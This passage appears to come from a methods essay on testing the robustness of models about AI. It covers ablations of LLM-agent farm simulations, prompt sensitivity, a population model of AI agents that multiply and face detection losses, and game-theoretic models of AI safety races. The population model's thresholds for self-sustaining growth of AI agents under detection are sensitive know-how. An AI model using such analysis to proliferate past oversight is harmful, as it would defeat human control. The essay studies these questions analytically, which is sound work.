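Eicher left mutation out of some scenarios to save computing time, and names pairwise combinations as a next step. Level 4 had seven scenarios, so adding the three pairs would have made ten. With many components, a full factorial becomes as impractical as a large grid sweep. A modeller can then run a chosen fraction of the combinations, assuming that interactions among many components at once are small. Another method, which needs fewer runs, is to remove each component from the full model as well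 as adding each one to the baseline. With three components, the removals would have produced the three missing pairs.

### Removing a rule from a constitution

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) performs a kind of ablation on agents that are language models. The simulation has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, each run by a language model. A barley farm and a hops farm have to trade to brew beer. Each then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. Every farm has a constitution, a short list of principles that the language model reads before each decision.

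A run lasts 100 rounds. In each round the program replaces 40 of the farms, and farms that invested more in expansion have a better chance of filling the vacant places and passing on their constitutions. The language model also has a 25 percent chance of rewriting one of each farm's principles from scratch, and all farms revise their whole constitution based on the round's results. Giving beer to humans does not help a farm grow, so selection works against generosity.

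The simplest constitution tells a farm to return at least half its beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. The next adds an enforcement rule that tells the farm to refuse trade with any partner that doesn't commit to returning at least 40 percent. Another adds a norm rule that tells the farm to refuse partners that don't restrict their own trading in the same way. Working back toward the simplest constitution removes one rule at a time.

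Removing the enforcement rule cut the beer that humans received per run from 3,412 units to 2,371, averaged over ten runs. Removing the norm rule hardly changed this total, which went from 3,472 to 3,412, because the rule had two effects that nearly cancelled out. It raised humans' share of the beer from 21.6 to 26.7 percent, but it also cut the proportion of possible trades that farms completed from 92 to 76 percent, which left less beer to share. An ablation that measures only the total can miss such effects.

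Chassang then tried a "pragmatic" constitution, which relaxes its demands when few others share with humans. It delivered 4,334 units. Unlike the norm version, it makes both sharing and trading conditional, and it gives farms the average share returned to humans in the last round. The comparison therefore supports the whole package but can't show which of these changes helped.

Chassang set the replacement and rewriting rates high to speed up evolution and make the runs cheaper, but these rates could affect how well the norm rule works. In the paper's mathematical model, norm enforcers that give away half their beer drive out any single rival type that starts with less than a third of the population. This protects them against rare mutants, but frequent rewriting can push the population past that limit. In the simulation, the share going to humans had fallen to about 6 percent by the last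 20 rounds under all three constitutions on the ladder. The rules delayed the decline without preventing it, and the length of the delay may depend on how high the two rates were set.

Adding a rule can also change how fast the other rules disappear. In the main runs, the program picks a principle to rewrite from ten possible slots, including empty ones. A sharing rule therefore starts with a 2.5 percent chance of a rewrite per round, however long the constitution is. In a variant, the program picks only from existing principles, so the chance starts at 12.5 percent with two principles and 6.25 percent with four. Any extra principle in this variant, even a useless one, would protect the sharing rule. Chassang acknowledges this bias and reports the variant as an additional check.

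The table shows the beer that humans received under each constitution with three language models. For one of the models, it includes results for both ways of choosing what to rewrite.

| Language model and set-up | Sharing only | With enforcement | With norm rule | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, ten runs | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Qwen3-8B, ten runs | 2,377 | 3,473 | 3,649 | 4,741 |
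| gpt-5-mini, all slots, one run | 2,524 | 3,320 | 4,319 | 5,294 |
| gpt-5-mini, existing principles only, one run | 3,062 | 4,255 | 3,792 | 4,962 |

Enforcement helped in every row, and the pragmatic constitution always did best. The norm rule raised the total by 30 percent in one of the gpt-5-mini rows and lowered it by 11 percent in the other. These changes could easily be due to chance. Judging by the spread of the gpt-6-luna runs, the difference between two single runs would typically vary by nearly 1,000 units, which is as large as either change.

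The totals in the two ten-run rows agree, but the norm rule affected trade differently in each. It reduced successful trades by 16 percentage points with gpt-6-luna, which explains that model's result, but by less than one point with Qwen3-8B.

### Prompts and models as assumptions

In Eicher's program, equations determine what a model's beliefs do. In Chassang's, the prompt (the text given to the language model) and the language model itself determine much of this. Both are structural assumptions, and a change to either that looks trivial to a human reader can have the same effect as adding a rule.

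Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how large such changes can be. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent's prompt described the strategic character it should play. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate, averaged over 30 runs for each version of the prompt, was 98.2 percent with a plain description and 23.0 percent with a more descriptive version of the same character.

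The effect of format on cooperation depended on the language model and on the opponent. Across the formats that Ye and colleagues tried, the largest difference in cooperation was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing from the plain to the descriptive version shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points on average when it played against a copy of itself, but by only 27 when it played against fixed strategies. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the shift was slightly larger against fixed strategies. Testing a prompt on one agent at a time can therefore badly underestimate its effect on a population.

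Ye and colleagues separate changes in how a prompt presents a situation from changes in the situation itself, but the two are not always easy to tell apart. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, simulated an epidemic in which 100 agents decided each day whether to stay at home. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" made no detectable difference, though with five runs per wording the study could have missed a small one. Replacing "knows" with "learns" made the agents more cautious. "Learns" suggests that the agents have only just found out about the virus, so it arguably describes a different situation.

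An ablation like Chassang's is hard to interpret because deleting a rule from a constitution also changes the prompt's length and wording. Researchers can repeat the removal with several phrasings of the remaining rules, or replace the deleted rule with a neutral sentence of similar length. If the result obtained with the original rule persists after the replacement, the rule's content was not responsible for it.

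A removal that changes nothing is also harder to interpret when the agents are language models. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated nine agents that farm, trade and rob each other, and that can submit to a robber in return for protection. In the baseline runs, all of them eventually submitted to a single ruler. Changing the numbers for aggressiveness and covetousness in the prompts had little effect. These traits may not matter for the outcome, or the numbers may have had little influence on GPT-3.5, which made the agents' decisions. Dai and colleagues suggest that language models may respond weakly to individual words.

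Limiting the agents' memory delayed the emergence of a ruler. In the baseline run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, a ruler emerged on day 21. When the agents could remember only the previous day, it took more than 90 days on average, and sometimes no ruler emerged. Erasing an agent's memory whenever it gained or lost power delayed the ruler to day 36. These figures come from three runs per setting, and Dai and colleagues warn that combining changes could have different or even opposite effects from making them separately.

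The paper takes the weak influence of most parameters as a sign that its model captures how social contracts form. But every version kept the rule that submission is permanent and that an agent who submits brings its followers along. Under this rule groups can merge but never split, so the society moves towards a single ruler whenever one leader submits to another. Letting agents leave their rulers would have been a more informative ablation than changing how aggressive the agents are.

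These results are also hard to reproduce. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, review 74 recent studies of social simulation with language models. They warn that agents' decisions can depend on the wording of the prompt, the settings for random sampling and the version of the language model. A small difference in one conversation enters the prompts for later ones and can change the course of the whole simulation. Repeated runs would show how often this happens, but each run is expensive. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) notes that researchers rarely carry out the sensitivity analysis these simulations need.

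Taillandier and colleagues say that even an exploratory result should persist across random seeds, paraphrased prompts and different families of language model. Chassang's finding about enforcement holds up well across seeds and language models, but it was not tested with paraphrased constitutions.

Taillandier and colleagues also propose replacing the language model with a simple rule fitted to the same data, then checking whether the collective outcome stays within a margin fixed in advance. The margin is necessary because a high p-value, like the 0.554 in Eicher's comparison, doesn't show that two results are the same. On Chassang's farms, the simple rule could accept trades and share beer as often as the language model did under each constitution. If enforcement still helped about as much, the effect would come from the rules of the farming game rather than from something specific to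 language models. The simple rule would also be cheap enough to run at the lower replacement and rewriting rates that Chassang avoided because of their cost.

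## Changing the equations of a population-growth model

A modeller can also replace one equation with another of a different form. If a result survives, the modeller may claim structural invariance, meaning that the result depends on the model's general structure and not on its particular equations or numbers. Crawley and Tanaka's model of a population of AI agents is good for testing such a claim because it is small enough to solve by hand and they try several alternative equations. The claim is that there is a critical population size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after W. C. Allee, who found with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

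### The growth equation

The model follows N, the number of active agents. In each unit of time, all the agents work together on one attempt to add more agents. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN agents on average, so κ (kappa) is the number added per existing agent. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its agents. On average, then,

growth per agent = κ × p(N) − μ.

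The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ and shrinks if p(N) is below it. If each agent instead made its own attempt, with a chance of success that didn't depend on N, the population would either grow at every size or shrink at every size. With κ and μ constant, the model has a threshold only if p changes with N.

To get a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of options. They assume that each extra level of depth removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, that each level multiplies the work by the same factor, and that a population's useful work is proportional to its size. Doubling the population then buys a fixed amount of extra depth, which multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β):

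p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the chance of success at a reference size N_ref, and β (beta) measures how much the agents gain from collaborating. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the threshold:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

The paper's base case uses inputs that are illustrative rather than measured: a reference size of 16, a p_ref of 0.10, a μ/κ of 0.20 and a β of 0.035. These give a threshold of 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would therefore see the population shrink, even though a population of 500 would grow.

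### Three other curves

The assumption that work is proportional to N is easy to doubt, since agents may duplicate each other's efforts or spend time coordinating. Crawley and Tanaka tried three alternatives and left the rest of the model unchanged, much as the biologist Richard Levins advised modellers to vary the doubtful parts and keep a common core.

| Useful work done by N agents | Proportional to | Sizes at which the population grows |
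|---|---|---|
| Base case | N | above about 463 |
| Sublinear | N^0.72 | above about 1,714 |
| Saturating | 1 − e^(−N/1500) | above about 550 |
| Congested | N × e^(−N/1500) | between about 761 and 2,610 |

The sublinear version replaces β with 0.72 × β, as the paper points out. A parameter sweep of β would already have covered this change, so it is hardly a new structure.

Saturation is a substantive change because it removes the guarantee of a threshold. In the base case, p(N) approaches 1 as the population grows, so the formula alone guarantees that it eventually passes μ/κ, as long as μ is smaller than κ. With saturation, p(N) levels off at about 0.232, just above the required 0.20. If β is below 0.0259, it levels off under 0.20 and no population grows.

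With congestion, p(N) peaks at 0.205 for 1,500 agents and then falls. This peak is half a percentage point above the μ/κ value of 0.20, so raising μ/κ to 0.21 would prevent growth. When the population does grow, it stops at about 2,610, because larger populations shrink. Crawley and Tanaka add that this version applies only if congestion is unavoidable. If surplus agents can sit idle or split into separate groups, work levels off instead of falling.

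So a lower threshold appears in all four versions at these settings, but unlimited growth does not. Ecologists have found a similar pattern in models of two species that help each other. Hale and Valdovinos (2021) reviewed some 90 years of these models in *Ecological theory of mutualism*. When the benefit rises in proportion to the partner's numbers, species that depend on each other can die out below a threshold and grow without limit above it. When the benefit saturates, the threshold remains, but populations above it settle at a stable size.

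### Shape and size

The existence of a threshold is a claim about the shape of the model's behaviour. The figure of 463 is a claim about size, and it is far more fragile. Changing only μ/κ gives

- at 0.15: 16 × (0.90/0.85)^28.57 = 16 × 5.12, or about 82 agents
- at 0.30: 16 × (0.90/0.70)^28.57 = 16 × 1,313, or about 21,000 agents.

A twofold range in one input moves the threshold by a factor of more than 250 because of the exponent 1/β. When β is 0.035, a 1 percent error in the bracket moves the threshold by about a third. If a laboratory measured the success rate of 0.10 in 100 trials, the standard error would be 0.03. A true rate of 0.13 would put the threshold at about 176, and a true rate of 0.07 would put it at about 1,180.

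Changing the equation and the parameter values together can also remove the threshold. When μ/κ is 0.30, the base case still has a threshold at 21,000, but the saturating version has none because its success rate never exceeds 0.232.

Ecologists are familiar with this difference between shape and size. *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect* compared three standard curves for an Allee effect among predators. All three produced the same types of behaviour in the same arrangement, but at fixed parameter values the maps of where each behaviour occurs could differ considerably, even when the curves were close together.

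### A proof for every rising curve

Four curves are a small sample. In *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*, Adamson and Morozov (2020) explain why testing more parameter values for each curve would not help much. The functions that satisfy a few biological requirements, such as always rising, form an infinite-dimensional space, but varying the parameters of one formula explores only as many dimensions as the formula has parameters. Mathematical biologists have long avoided the problem by proving results from general properties of the functions, a tradition that goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov's work on predators and prey.

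The threshold has a short proof of this kind. Suppose that κ and μ are constant, and that p(N) is continuous, always rises with N, and is below μ/κ at some small size and above it at some larger one. Then there is exactly one critical size, below which populations shrink and above which they grow.

*Proof.* A continuous curve that goes from below μ/κ to above it must equal μ/κ somewhere, at a size N\*. Because p always rises, it is below μ/κ at every size smaller than N\* and above μ/κ at every larger size. Growth per agent, κ × p(N) − μ, is therefore negative below N\* and positive above it. ∎

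This establishes the result for the base case, the sublinear version, the saturating version with β above 0.0259, and every untested rising curve. Congestion behaves differently because p then falls at large sizes. Continuity matters little, because a curve that jumps over μ/κ also separates shrinking populations from growing ones.

The proof is easy because its premises are strong. It assumes that success rises with numbers and eventually passes μ/κ, which is nearly everything needed to show that a threshold exists. The proof doesn't depend on the search tree, the power law or the value of β. A critic can therefore challenge the existence of a threshold by doubting that success ever passes μ/κ, but not by attacking the search tree.

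Weisberg and Reisman had supported the Volterra principle by finding it in one predator–prey model after another. In *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, Räz (2017) proved it for a class of models by leaving two curves unspecified. The proof requires only that prey never reproduce faster per head as they become more numerous, and that each predator always eats more when there are more prey. Under these conditions, a poison that harms both species lowers the ratio of predators to prey at equilibrium. Two models that Weisberg had checked separately are special cases of this result.

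The proof also exposed an error in how Weisberg and Reisman had stated the principle. They had claimed that it holds for any system in which predators reduce prey and prey support predators. Räz found that it can fail in such a system if the prey's growth rate per head rises steeply enough with their numbers, which is plausible when prey are scarce. Checking more models would have revealed the error only if one of them had included this feature.

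These proofs have limits too. Räz's proof covers one family of differential equations and does not extend to simulations of individual animals. It also concerns equilibria, but some of the models it covers cycle instead of settling at one. The threshold proof applies only when κ and μ are constant.

### When losses and gains depend on size

Crawley and Tanaka state both assumptions and say how each might fail. Larger populations might be easier to detect, which would raise μ, and they might run short of resources, which would lower κ. The three alternative curves test neither possibility.

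In this variant, κ = 1 and the loss fraction is 0.20 × (N/16)^0.1, where N is the number of agents. The loss fraction equals its base-case value of 0.20 at 16 agents and rises by about 7 percent each time the number of agents doubles, since 2^0.1 is about 1.07. The success curve is unchanged.

| Agents | Gain per agent | Loss per agent | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
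| 100 | 0.156 | 0.240 | 0.65 |
| 463 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.71 |
| 4,200 | 0.259 | 0.349 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.389 | 0.603 | 0.64 |

The population grows only if the last column exceeds 1, and it never does. A 1 percent increase in N raises losses by 0.1 percent and the gain by β × (1 − p)/p percent. The second figure falls as p rises, and the two are equal when p = 0.035/0.135 = 0.259, at about 4,200 agents. The ratio therefore peaks there, at 0.74, and no population of any size grows. (The loss fraction can't exceed 1, but capping it there makes no difference, because the gain is always below 1.)

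A slower rise in losses has a milder effect. If losses rise by 3.5 percent per doubling (an exponent of 0.05), growth begins at about 6,200 agents. At around 4 percent per doubling (an exponent near 0.06), growth disappears. Losses could also fall as the population grows, as they did for Allee's goldfish. If the loss fraction fell by 7 percent per doubling, the threshold would drop from 463 agents to about 126.

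The gains matter just as much. The model assumes that a success adds agents in proportion to the number already there. If each success added a fixed 16 agents instead, the gain per agent would be 16 × p(N)/N, which falls from 0.10 at 16 agents to 0.007 at 463. Larger populations would then do worse than the one the laboratory tested. Scarcity can have a similar effect. If there is room for 10,000 agents and κ falls in proportion to the places already taken, the gain per agent peaks at 0.199, near 1,100 agents, just below the 0.20 needed.

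A better theorem uses the ratio of gains to losses, R(N) = κ(N) × p(N) / μ(N). If R is continuous, always rises with N, and goes from below 1 to above 1, the earlier proof applies unchanged. A rising success curve doesn't guarantee a threshold, and it isn't necessary for one, since falling losses can produce a threshold by themselves. The model's core assumption is that gains outpace losses as the population grows, and collaboration is one way that could happen.

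Even this theorem describes averages. All the agents share a single attempt per unit of time, so with κ = 1 and μ = 0.20 a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At p = 0.20 the average multiplier is exactly 1, which is why the threshold is 463 agents. But one success in five attempts multiplies the population by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 0.74, so a typical run shrinks while a few lucky runs grow enough to keep the average from falling. A typical run grows only if p exceeds about 0.275, which requires around 7,800 agents. With κ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02, which have the same ratio, it requires about 615.

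*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* studies populations that grow by one of two random factors in this way. Going by its title, the typical run's growth should not be treated as a chance of survival. A full answer would need a simulation of separate agents. Thresholds do occur in simulations of individuals, though for other reasons. In *ASCENT*, simulated wild populations on the island of Príncipe died out if they started with fewer than about 300 members. This threshold was not written into the program, and arose partly because mates became hard to find.

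### Evidence about the real curve

Crawley and Tanaka fitted their success curve to published results on how groups of AI agents improve with size. The results cover one language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at five levels of reasoning effort on two benchmarks. Each fit uses three data points, for 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the first fixes where the curve starts. The fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on the software security benchmark and from 0.113 to 0.328 on the web search benchmark. In the base case, these values give thresholds from about 1,800 down to 23. The source reports no standard errors, and neither benchmark tests whether a population can add members to itself. Crawley and Tanaka call the fits a consistency check and warn that many other curves would pass through the same points.

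Tests on small groups can't settle which curve is right, however carefully someone runs them. At 64 agents, the base, saturating and congested versions of the model all give a success rate between 14.1 and 14.3 percent, and it would take about a million trials to tell the base version from the congested one. At 10,000 agents, the rates are 28, 23 and 9 percent, respectively.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups of agents, which rebuilt existing programs from scratch in six hours. On pandoc, a document converter, a single agent passed 33.9 percent of the final tests, 128 agents passed 50.9 percent and 1,024 agents passed 55.1 percent. This implies a β of about 0.056 over the whole range, but the implied value drops from 0.061 below 128 agents to 0.042 above, which may be an early sign of saturation or just noise. Across the five hardest programs, going from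 1 agent to 128 implies a β of about 0.026, almost exactly the value below which the saturating version has no threshold.

In other experiments, adding agents eventually helped little or even lowered accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured how many independent answers a group of agents contributes. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies of a small model contributed as much as about six independent agents when they couldn't see each other's answers, but as much as fewer than two when they debated. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents. With the larger models, accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell as the group grew. Both studies used much weaker models than Zhan and colleagues did, and their agents discussed a single question instead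 of dividing up a large job.

The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups and found that the effect of coordination on performance ranged from an 80.8 percent gain on a financial task to a 70.0 percent loss on a planning task. The premise that p rises with N is therefore reasonable for work that agents can divide but doubtful as a general rule.

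None of these studies measured κ or μ. Ecologists have the same difficulty with living populations. According to *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, theorists understand the consequences of Allee effects well, but the effects themselves are "exceedingly poorly documented", mainly because sparse organisms are hard to find and study.

Crawley and Tanaka do not claim to know how close real populations are to a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. They recommend enlarging populations gradually in controlled environments, measuring success, gains and losses along the way, and repeating the measurements for each new generation of models.

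## Comparing different models of an AI race

Crawley and Tanaka's alternative curves all belonged to one model, so they shared its other assumptions. A more demanding check is to compare models that researchers built separately for the same process. If models with different actors, rules and mathematics lead to the same conclusion, it is less likely to depend on the details of any one of them. AI races are a good case because researchers have modelled them several times, using both conventional game theory and evolutionary models.

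### Teams that give up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI works, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

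The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and now runs an extra risk of ε when it does. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. Safety therefore falls with enmity and the number of teams. It rises with μ, because cutting safety is less likely to change the winner when capabilities differ widely.

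Information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, even its own. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance.

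Armstrong and colleagues also report exceptions. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 56 percent if they are private. If capabilities are private, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 percent to 72 percent at μ = 1, but lowers it from 3.0 percent to 1.3 percent at μ = 5. It falls at μ = 5 because only weak teams take risks when capabilities are private, and a weak team rarely wins against four others when capability matters a lot.

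Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one structural assumption of this model, that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, again capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1, 88 percent at m = 10 and nearly always at m = 50. The older rule is the limit as m grows.

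When capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested encouraging teams to keep what they know secret when enmity or μ is high. Whether that is good advice depends partly on how much luck affects research.

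### Developers who copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model instead of a Nash equilibrium. Developers race in pairs. A race takes W rounds of safe work, but an unsafe developer works s times as fast and avoids a safety cost c in every round. Each round, the pair divides market income b in proportion to speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p_r. Developers then compare average payoffs per round and tend to copy those who earned more.

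The standard settings are s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1 and B = 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so market income hardly matters. Counting only the prize, a developer earns the following per round.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 150 × (1 − p_r) | 75 × (1 − p_r) |

An all-safe population earns more than an all-unsafe one if 50 exceeds 75 × (1 − p_r), which means p_r is above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. But imitation favours safe work only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones when half the population is unsafe. That requires 50 + 0 to exceed 225 × (1 − p_r), so p_r must be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. In the "dilemma zone" between 0.33 and 0.78, developers become unsafe although all of them would earn more if they were all safe. Han and colleagues advise against enforcing safety in the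 "innovation zone" below 0.33.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so payoffs depend mainly on market income. This makes it useful to reciprocate, which means working safely in the first round and then copying the rival's last move. Without monitoring, imitation favours an always-safe strategy over an unsafe one only when p_r is above 0.64, but it favours reciprocators once p_r reaches 0.25. An unsafe rival can exploit a reciprocator for only one round, which has little effect over a million rounds but in a short race gives the rival a lead and the whole prize.

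The 0.25 figure is somewhat too favorable, because the payoff matrix does not apply the disaster risk to a reciprocator's own unsafe rounds. Applying it would raise the boundary to 0.5, which is still better than 0.64.

Monitoring can make developers too cautious by the model's standard. Suppose customers discover and reject an unsafe product half the time, and p_r is 0.1. Developers would earn 1.35 per round if they all worked unsafely and 1 if they all worked safely, but imitation favours safe work. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

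The advice about short races depends on counting income per round. Over a whole race, two safe developers each get 5,000 from the prize, while two unsafe ones each expect 5,000 × (1 − p_r), which is less. The unsafe pair does better per round only because it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100. Counting per round makes sense if developers can immediately start another race of equal value, but not if the prize is lasting supremacy that can be won only once. If developers compared totals per race, the innovation zone would almost vanish and the dilemma zone would stretch from nearly zero to 0.67.

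### Networks and voluntary commitments

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) keeps these payoffs but leaves out the reciprocators and places the developers on a network, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely change. On a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many links, unsafe work becomes much rarer in short races, and the region that needs regulation shrinks but does not disappear.

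Much of this effect arises because a developer's success is measured by its total income from all its races. Suppose p_r is 0.5 and a safe hub has 40 neighbours, half of them safe. The hub earns 20 × 50 = 1,000. An unsafe developer with four neighbours, all safe, earns 4 × 75 = 300, so the unsafe developer will tend to copy the hub. If each developer's income is divided by its number of links, the figures are 25 and 75, and the hub will tend to copy the unsafe developer. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs this way, the results nearly matched those of the evenly connected populations. Adding up payoffs suits a company that competes in 40 separate markets, but not one with 40 rivals for a single prize.

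In simulations of long races, making only the best-connected developer permanently safe, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe. This happened even at low risk, where universal safety counts as a loss in the model.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) extends the short race by letting two developers agree beforehand to work safely. If one breaks the agreement, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does so also loses some speed. In the main setting, the penalty cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer.

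If punishment does little harm to the punisher and applies to every unsafe developer, it suppresses unsafe work in much of the innovation zone as well. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. When commitments are voluntary, developers who openly refuse to commit go unpunished, and they prevail where the risk is low. Refusing is less successful in the dilemma zone, because developers who are willing to commit and punish will work unsafely against anyone who refuses. The results held at a tenth and at ten times the standard selection strength. But varying the selection strength does not test whether there is an innovation zone, and over-regulation is a problem only if there is one.

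### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states over many periods. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which can rise by one each period. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version of a technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3, deployment is safe and certain to work. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1.

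In this model, making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example with e = 0.3, both states avoid their most powerful versions when deploying one carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If research brings that chance below about 17 percent, they use the most powerful version at every stage. The total risk falls again only after further safety improvements.

A close race can also be safer than one with a clear leader. Let σ₁ be the chance that deploying a basic version neither wins the race nor causes a disaster. Under certain conditions on the other risks, the state behind gambles if e × (1 − σ₁) exceeds a threshold. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable version that it understands better, so the risk falls. Below the threshold, the state behind holds back, so the risk rises if it catches up. If e × (1 − σ₁) is no more than twice the disaster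 risk of a cautious deployment, both states wait until the technology is safe. Stafford and colleagues derived these results for the least risky equilibrium, so they assume that the states coordinate on it.

### Shared assumptions and opposite advice

| Model | Who decides | What unsafe work buys | Who bears the harm | How behaviour changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | A higher score, and the highest score wins | All teams | Teams choose their best response | Enmity raises the risk, and information usually does |
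| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | Better odds of winning | Both states | States choose their best response | Public information is safer than private unless the race is highly decisive |
| Han and colleagues, basic model | Developers racing in pairs | Speed and lower costs | The unsafe developer | Developers copy high earners | Short races favour unsafe work, and reciprocity helps in long ones |
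| Cimpeanu and colleagues | Developers on a network | Speed and lower costs | The unsafe developer | Developers copy successful neighbours | Uneven networks reduce the need for regulation |
| Han and colleagues, commitments | Developers who can make promises | Speed and lower costs | The unsafe developer | Developers copy high earners | Voluntary commitments with penalties avoid over-regulation |
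| Stafford and colleagues | Two states | A more capable technology sooner | Both states | States choose their best response as knowledge grows | A close race is safer if enmity is high and the laggard is capable |

All six models assume that unsafe work improves the chance of winning and that winning is better than losing. Their main shared result, that competitors can end up taking more risk than is good for them as a group, follows almost directly from these assumptions. A competitor gains from cutting safety when the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning over losing, exceeds the extra chance of disaster, multiplied by its own loss in a disaster. The group gains nothing from the extra chance of winning, because raising one competitor's chance lowers another's, so each competitor has a reason to take risks that the group lacks. A seventh model with the same assumptions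 would very likely produce the same result, so the number of models adds little evidence for it.

The models also agree on some results that follow less directly from their assumptions. Lower enmity reduces the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model and never raises it in Stafford and colleagues' model, though the evolutionary models have no enmity parameter. Additional competitors usually worsen outcomes. When Han and colleagues let more than two developers race at once, the dilemma zone grew, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins. The core assumptions don't guarantee that more competitors worsen outcomes, as the exception for five teams with private information shows.

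Several policy conclusions reverse from one model to another. In the older model, *Racing to the Precipice*, helping the second team catch up either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged when all teams' capabilities are public. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the same help can make the race safer, because a state that catches up also learns how to deploy the technology more safely. Teams in the older model don't gain this knowledge as their capability grows.

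The models also differ on whether enforcing safety can do harm. It can't harm the competitors as a group in either of those two models, where finishing sooner has no value in itself. In the evolutionary models, enforcing safety in a short race lowers welfare whenever p_r is below 0.33. These models can favor accepting a 30 percent chance of an AI disaster because they define welfare as the average income of developers, and a disaster costs a developer only what it has earned. Han and colleagues also tried sharing the harm among the participants in a race, but this still leaves out harm to the public. Including that harm would shrink the innovation zone and possibly eliminate it.

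### How independent the models are

Three of the six papers overlap too much to count as independent checks. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts co-wrote all three evolutionary papers, which use nearly the same payoff matrix, the same imitation rule and the same standard values for b, c and B. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, summarises the basic model and the work on sanctions and commitments as steps in one line of research. The later papers show the effect of adding a network or a promise to the first model. They are structural variations on it, so an error in its payoffs would probably affect all three.

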